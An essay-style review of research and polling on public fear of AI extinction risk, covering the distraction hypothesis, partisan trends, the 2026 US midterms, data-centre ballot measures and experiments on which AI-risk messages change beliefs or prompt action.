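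Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes of growing concern about a threat. An *intrinsic* cause is new evidence, such as a report that the climate is deteriorating faster than scientists thought. An *extrinsic* cause provides no evidence, as when a well-acted film frightens people. They regard ChatGPT's abilities as an intrinsic reason to worry a little more about superintelligence, and the popularity of *Terminator* as an extrinsic one. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity, also prompted discussion of whether this could happen, although no fungus of the genus it depicts is known to infect mammals.

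Fear of AI does owe something to fiction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity" after which machines far surpass people. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Agar and Vilaça deliberately avoid estimating how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can show that films are a poor reason to fear one, but not that people fear it too much. They also grant that *The Day After Tomorrow* raised concern about climate change by depicting a sudden ice age that scientists don't consider realistic, so a misleading film can move concern in the right direction.

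Critics' fear that Skynet makes people worry less about climate change relies on the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which did badly when researchers tested it during the pandemic. Films may have more influence on which AI disaster people imagine. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997 and then launches nuclear weapons, whereas gradual disempowerment has no villain and would not happen on a particular date.

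### Testing the distraction hypothesis

According to the *distraction hypothesis*, warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm that AI already does. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that they might distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from problems such as mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

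The experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

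The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. The figures in brackets are P values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
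| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one did. Participants in Study 2 rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance. In Study 3, which was larger, the same rating rose by 0.11 points. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29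 points, so a fall of much more than 0.2 points is unlikely.

In Study 1, the extinction headlines also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm, perhaps because any alarming news makes AI seem powerful. All groups in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people think bias or job losses matter less. It is weaker evidence about distraction outside the experiments, because participants could give every risk a high score, whereas newspapers have limited space, parliaments limited time and foundations limited money. The experiments measured perceived risk, but distraction may work mainly by making other risks less prominent, as when news of COVID-19 displaced coverage of the opioid crisis. They also can't establish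 how years of warnings affect legislators, funders and editors, because participants saw only one set of headlines.

Government actions give the hypothesis only mixed support. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 summit in Paris. The British government's list of chronic risks likewise covers AI's present harms but not loss of control. These examples don't show what governments would have done without warnings of extinction, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction has come to dominate policy.

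### How low should the bar be?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that people should investigate the risk of extinction from AI even if the critics are right that the evidence for it is thin, because the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

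Price was replying to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He thinks the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside, since they must show that catastrophe is unlikely enough to set aside. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Before the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, managers had overruled engineers who warned against launching in the cold. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a much stricter limit of about 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

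To see what his argument supports, suppose that faulty medical software will certainly kill 2,000 people, and that a new AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Multiplying the number of deaths by their probability gives an expected loss of 2,000 lives for the software and 80,000 for the AI system.

- A research programme with a 1% chance of finding a way to remove the AI danger would save 800 lives on average. It would be worth funding if the same money could save only 500 lives elsewhere.
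- A ban on the system would save 80,000 lives on average. If the system would also have discovered a drug that saved 200,000 people, the ban would cost more lives than it saved.
- If the chance of extinction were 1 in 1,000, the ban would save 8 million lives on average and would easily be worth it.

A tiny probability can therefore justify research without justifying a ban.

Like Jonas's rule, this reasoning could justify endless alarms. Agar and Vilaça point out that a group of friends could think of many ways for humanity to die out in an hour, and even briefly investigating each would be expensive. Anyone can also make up for a tiny probability by imagining a larger loss, a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. A 1 in 10 billion chance of losing 10 quadrillion future lives is an expected loss of a million lives, although nobody could tell that probability apart from zero.

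Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but answers that people have to rely on experts to decide which alarms deserve attention. He adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think estimates of extinction risk from AI should guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but AI forecasters have neither comparable cases nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Price replies that people who manage risks usually have to work with rough, disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. If the evidence is too weak to justify a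 figure of 5%, it is also too weak for sceptics to justify one below 1 in 100,000, and that uncertainty is a reason to do more research.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should fund more research on AI's risks, require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, they are arguing against aggressive safety laws such as the California bill, not laws against present harms such as deepfakes. They particularly oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such limits might help contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate power, which they consider the more likely danger. Price's rule doesn't settle whether to impose such limits, because extreme concentration of power could also permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

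## What the public believes about AI catastrophe and how much weight it gives it

Most Americans say they worry that AI could destroy humanity, but few of them treat it as one of the country's most pressing problems. People who don't believe in the danger may need better evidence, but even much more evidence might not change what people do if they already believe in it and put other problems first.

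Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans are very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% are somewhat concerned. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Company leaders and a departing researcher had warned about AI that month, so concern may have been unusually high.

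Two other September polls had similar results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes an online poll of 2,064 adults that Politico published. In it, 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

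Most people also want limits on AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Support for a complete halt depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. When the Politico poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Some of that 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

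In the September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Earlier in the year, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found that 47% thought the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 5% thought they did. Even so, about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while a minority of 26% shared Kayser-Bril's suspicion that the warnings are marketing.

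### Why the figures differ

Pollsters get very different figures for the public's fear of AI, largely because they ask different questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of American voters for the publication The Argument. YouGov asked Americans about the dangers of technology in general, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports an older survey about AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked British adults to list three likely causes of human extinction without suggesting any. The table compares these four surveys with the Quinnipiac and Politico polls.

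| Source | Date and sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, 1,202 US adults | They are concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune (Politico poll) | September 2026, 2,064 US adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | Early 2026, Americans | They are concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
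| MarketingProfs | November–December 2024, 1,110 US adults | They are concerned about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% |
| Jain | May–June 2026, 3,008 US registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Rethink Priorities | July–August 2024, 1,452 British adults | AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years (unprompted) | 9% |

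Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can truthfully say they are concerned that it could happen, but can't call it likely. "Moderate risk" is vaguer, since one person may mean 2% and another 40%, and people with no idea may choose a middle option. So the difference between 36% in 2024 and 73% in September 2026 doesn't show that fear of AI doubled.

Survey answers also depend on prompting. When YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes of extinction in 2023, about 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38% picking it from a list and 58% naming it without one. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. Earlier surveys with open questions found similar unprompted figures for AI, about 7% in the United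 States and 11% in the Netherlands. All of these surveys predate the events of 2026, and more people might name AI now.

Asking for probabilities avoids vague labels, but the answers still depend heavily on how researchers ask. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the median American put the chance of extinction this century from any cause at 5%, even though extinction from any cause can't be less likely than extinction from AI alone.

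### Trends and the ideological gap

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. In one of the longer series, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 (when the wording differed slightly) and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. It had reached 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, most recently in June 2026.

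The flat line is surprising given how much AI improved over those three years, but Pew's question only compares concern with excitement. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become much more frightened since then without changing their answer.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same, at 45% and 44%.

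Most of this gap may be recent. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.) found no significant link between political views and overall concern about AI among 403 American adults in October 2025, though a larger sample might have detected a small one. At the end of May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In a late September AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two pollsters worded their questions differently, which may explain part of the change.

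Cultural cognition predicts such a gap, but people's values rarely change much in three years, so the theory doesn't explain why the gap was absent in 2023. Cues from party leaders seem a more likely explanation. President Trump opposes slowing AI down and has dismissed warnings of extinction, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. Some liberals may have come to see AI as one more thing his government is getting wrong. Saad (2026) found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in 2026, so part of the gap may reflect general discontent.

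Conservatives did not become less worried, and the partisan gap is smaller on some questions. In the Politico poll, 60% of 2024 Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Most Republicans and most Democrats told AP-NORC it was important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### How highly people rank AI

AI ranks well below the cost of living when voters say what matters to them. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, 85% put the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI (EconoTimes). Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about four in ten registered voters in the same poll wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for Congress. Investigating the Trump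 administration had about as much support, and ending military aid to Israel had less.

AI is a middling issue by these figures, but respondents could choose as many issues as they liked. The Argument's survey allowed only two, and 6% of voters chose AI. Some of the difference may be real growth between June and October, but most of it is probably due to the limit, since people who consider AI important can still rank two other issues above it.

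People's behaviour seems to show even less alarm, but their use of AI is weak evidence that they don't believe in the danger. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. But one person who gives up a chatbot loses its help immediately without noticeably reducing the danger, much as one passenger who skips a flight makes no noticeable difference to the climate.

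Fear may still affect how often people use AI. YouGov (2026) found in March that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% against 61%), but less likely to use it regularly (18% against 28%). Using AI may also affect how much people fear it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a July survey of 5,154 adults, concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

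Donations and letters to officials would be better evidence of how seriously people take AI risk than chatbot use is, because they require money or time and bring no immediate personal benefit. A survey could ask people who fear AI and people who fear climate change how often they have donated or written to officials about it. If those who fear AI did much less than those who fear climate change equally strongly, something other than disbelief would have to explain the difference.

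### AI in the November 2026 elections

Candidates of both parties in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). However, campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favoured AI safety did well.

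The clearest results concerned data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and that voters sided against the centres in nearly all of them. National opinion is similar, with 72% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll opposing an AI data centre in their own community. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University saying that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

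The results of ballot measures on data centres show that people who rank AI low in national polls will act against part of the industry when the harm is close and they have a way to prevent it. Unlike a diffuse risk, a proposed data centre has an owner, a site and an effect on local bills, and residents can vote to stop it. The results don't show that voters were trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, because opponents mostly talked about bills, water and air pollution. The measures also came from places where data centres were already controversial.

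### Why fear of AI rarely makes it a priority

People may rank AI catastrophe low because they don't really believe what they tell pollsters, or believe it only weakly. Weak belief alone might explain the ranking. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, people set a 30% threshold for prioritizing extinction risk, so someone who gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone can consistently worry more about rent.

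This can't easily explain the 27% of voters in The Argument's survey who called extinction from AI likely. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI, or roughly 7% of the believers. Another 4% of voters included AI without thinking extinction likely, which is 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding could account for a difference that small, so the belief seems to have had hardly any influence on whether people put AI in their top two.

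The question as Jain describes it has no deadline, so some of the 27% may expect extinction in the distant future. Others may have answered strongly to express a general dislike of AI. Researchers could check by asking people how likely extinction is by a certain date and then looking at their long-term plans. People who are almost certain that AI will destroy humanity within 20 years have little reason to save for a pension that starts later than that.

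A second explanation is low efficacy, the feeling that one can do little about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* to the Associated Press and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes a public that is anxious about AI but sees its expansion as almost inevitable. The data-centre votes fit this explanation well, because voters there had an obvious way to act. But the measures also promised to protect their electricity bills, so they may have voted for that reason instead. A fairer test would compare similar towns facing the same kind of project, some with a ballot measure and some without, to see whether residents of the towns with a measure become more active on AI in general.

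Competing concerns also explain much of how the public weighs AI catastrophe. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that petrol prices rose 9.1% in September and that energy cost 20.4% more than a year earlier. Families notice those increases every week. Extinction also competes with other worries about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. In YouGov's survey on technology, 84% of people were concerned about misinformation and 41% about the end of the human race.

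People also worry more about AI's effects on society than on themselves. Travis M. found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among the 16 dangers participants rated. Gradually ceding control to AI, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, ranked seventh, though the differences in the middle of the ranking were small.

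The last explanation is that people reasonably leave the problem to the government. Few voters name air safety as a top issue, because they assume regulators are dealing with it, but they would be furious if regulators stopped. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, so people seem to think it is the government's job.

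In March 2026, however, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes similar doubts across age groups and education levels. About four in ten adults in the September AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, so the worried voters among them have no obvious candidate to support. Delegation would be a good explanation for AI's low ranking if the people who trusted regulators most also ranked AI lowest. If people who distrust regulators rank it just as low, they may have given up on the problem rather than delegated it.

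A single survey could distinguish between the four explanations by asking each person how likely they think an AI catastrophe is by a given date, how much they think they could do about it, which problems they rank above it, and whom they trust to deal with it. Researchers could then see which answers best predict who donates, writes to a representative or votes on AI. They could also question the same people again when petrol is cheaper or the war with Iran has ended. If competing concerns are the main obstacle, AI should then rise in their rankings even though their view of the danger has not changed.

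## Which messages about AI risk change minds or behaviour

Campaigners who want the public to demand controls on advanced AI disagree about what to tell people. Some say plainly that AI could kill everyone, while others talk about threats closer to home, such as harm to jobs and children, because most people already say they fear an AI catastrophe but few make it a priority. A message can change what people believe without changing what they do, and most experiments on AI messages have measured only belief or stated intentions.

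### Two strategies

The best case for talking about extinction starts with the campaigners' goal of halting the most powerful AI. A halt is an odd remedy for job losses or for chatbots that flatter teenagers, so people who have heard only about those harms have little reason to demand one. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs also hides the real reason for the campaign, and supporters may feel misled when they find out. Extinction warnings also seem to have little downside, since Hoes and Gilardi found that they left concern about present harms intact.

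Messages about catastrophic risk can also work on small, influential audiences. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, argues against using extinction to mobilise the public. But it reports that the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

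The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an effort to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end civilisation. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people to explain it. He appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary, *The AI Doc*. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, but that figure doesn't measure what viewers thought of the message.

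*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the other strategy. It argues that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, so campaigners first have to make AI matter to voters, and that the quickest way to do this is to connect it with things voters already care about. A law passed in response to one harm may then help with others. For example, public anger about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against catastrophic risks. Environmental policy similarly grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

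The weakness of campaigning on near-term harms is that the support it wins may not extend to policies against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues concede this, and also that a campaign could end with nothing more than age limits on chatbots. Leicht (2025), in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, expects a successful movement to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and its message would have to suit the people who hold them. Those people may want measures that do nothing about loss of control. For example, a retraining grant helps a redundant clerk but doesn't make AI safer, and if a town rejects a data centre, the developer may build it in the next county.

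Some evidence suggests that the two sets of policies can share supporters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans turned a dial to rate messages as they heard them. Participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People evidently don't have to believe that AI could cause extinction to approve of measures that would make it less likely. But approving of a policy in a focus group is easy, and campaigners need people who will still support it when a company threatens to move jobs abroad.

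### Ranking eighteen messages

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of these at random and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high score.

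Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, all three of which did about equally well. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Existential risk had the lowest average, but it ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it came last in every demographic group is wrong. Mental health also scored poorly, largely because of one message in which a user says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst equally often.

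Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 60 ÷ 18), so the ranking is probably not due to sampling error. But the method compares messages only with one another, so the ranking doesn't show how many people any of the six themes would persuade. Respondents also had to predict their own behaviour, which people are not very good at.

A field trial on climate messages shows that such predictions can mislead. For *Tell don’t ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to show advertisements for local climate talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. Some users saw a polite invitation and others an urgent instruction. People said they preferred the polite wording, but the urgent wording drew more clicks, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026). Clicking a link is a very small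 action, but the researchers observed it instead of relying on self-reports.

Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the answer. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They want to find messages that work, which gives them a reason to test honestly, but they recommend a strategy that organisations like theirs would carry out. Their focus groups also complicate the success of the jobs theme, because participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often assumed that they would have to retrain.

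### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. One is exponential growth bias, which makes a rapid AI takeover seem unrealistic. Another is that people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The third, mortality avoidance, comes from terror management theory. According to this theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and people protect themselves from it by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. The argument has four steps:

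1. A message that AI will kill everyone reminds people that they will die.
2. The reminder makes them anxious.
3. They reduce the anxiety by rejecting the message, or by holding more firmly to what they already believed.
4. The message therefore gets attention because it is so bold, but does not lead to action.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. In one of the theory's classic experiments, Americans who had thought about their own death became more favourable towards an author who praised their country. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment across many laboratories in *Many Labs 4* and did not find the effect.

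Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also count against their explanation that reminders of death make people look away. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old chatbot user. If the explanation were right, parents should have avoided the story, but they seem to have done the opposite. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than several themes that don't involve death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion. They explain that viewers could relate to it because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but it would mean that people respond to a danger they can relate to even when it reminds them of death.

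People who reject extinction warnings give more ordinary reasons than avoiding thoughts of death. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that Americans who disagreed most often said other problems should come first. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% thought people would keep it under control. These answers can't rule out mortality avoidance, since someone in denial about death would probably not say so, but they do show that it isn't needed to explain why many people disagree.

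### Did extinction warnings mobilise anyone in 2026?

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass mobilisation. Three months later, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, had drawn a few dozen people to a protest the previous summer.

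The march was small for London, and not everyone came because they feared extinction. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, and both groups turned out in equal numbers, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence said his main concern was being turned into a paperclip, but Transformer also found illustrators who feared for their work and people worried about the water that data centres use.

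Opposition to data centres grew much larger. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts over 800 community groups in 49 American states. It contrasts the London march with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a project. The comparison favours the petition, because signing takes far less time than marching and the townspeople were trying to stop one building rather than a worldwide industry. Even so, the claim that extinction warnings had not created a mass movement held up fairly well in early 2026.

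The warnings may still have had some effect. Fear of AI was widespread by September, and groups that favoured AI safety did well in the November elections. But by then people had also seen new AI products, layoffs and the Hugging Face attack, so nobody can say how much of this the warnings caused.

### A British trial that measured action

*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal by the think tank Social Change Lab, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who are concerned about AI and the few who take part in campaigns. To test which AI harms move people to act, the think tank planned to give separate groups material on different harms and see who signed a petition or joined a campaign.

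*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered the design in advance and randomly assigned participants to messages about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

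This is better evidence than the American ranking, because each person read about one harm and then had a chance to act. But the index scores themes relative to the top one, which is set at 100. It doesn't show how many extra people acted, and extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers did. The total number of signatures also doesn't show which material prompted them. The link with anger is only a correlation, and people who already disliked AI companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign.

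The two studies disagree about jobs less than they seem to, because they tested different themes. The environment did better than jobs in the British study but was not among the six themes in the American one, which may be why jobs came first there. The British study did not test children's use of AI companions, which did well in the American study. Neither study shows that one theme is best everywhere.

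The messages that frighten people most may also differ from those that get them to act. Transformer reports other findings from Social Change Lab that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. If the British results are right, a different message is better at getting signatures.

Fear about jobs doesn't reliably lead people to demand government action, so warnings about job losses may be a poor way to get a law passed, even if they are the easiest way to get people's attention. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that job-disrupting AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues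 (2026) likewise begin by observing that AI is widely expected to transform work but has not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies.

### Can arguments raise people's estimates?

On 11 March 2026 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

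The median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers recorded 40–60% as 50% and 60–80% as 70%, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

The table shows how the results varied with how much people had already heard about the subject. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

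| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as we would expect if the arguments caused the change, since experts had heard them before. But newcomers might also be more eager to give the answer a confident speaker seems to want. The study had no control group, the speaker co-wrote it, and the researchers did not check whether the change lasted. The 89 people had all chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey didn't answer the second,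 perhaps including some who left early because they were unconvinced.

Written arguments changed people's views much less in four informal polls from September 2024. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the polls, which surveyed about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of 11 arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3%.

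One of the 11 arguments was a dummy about how AI might contribute a lot to music. Readers found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, but it ranked third from bottom at raising their estimates. With about 45 readers per argument, much of the ranking could be chance. But if people find an irrelevant paragraph compelling, their opinion of an argument is a poor guide to whether it has persuaded them. This is a problem for studies that ask people whether their views have changed, such as a pilot study by Wilson in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risk.

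Counterarguments seemed to make a big difference. The first poll listed some below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose overall. The numbers are tiny, and the polls took place one after another instead of assigning people at random. Still, a message tested on its own will probably do worse in public, where opponents will answer it. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to reply to them.

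### Who gives the warning

The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts polls, although campaigners use it often. This may be partly because the experts it mentioned put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while the average reader started at 24%. As a commenter on the results suggested, readers may have moved towards the experts' figure, which for many meant lowering their own estimate.

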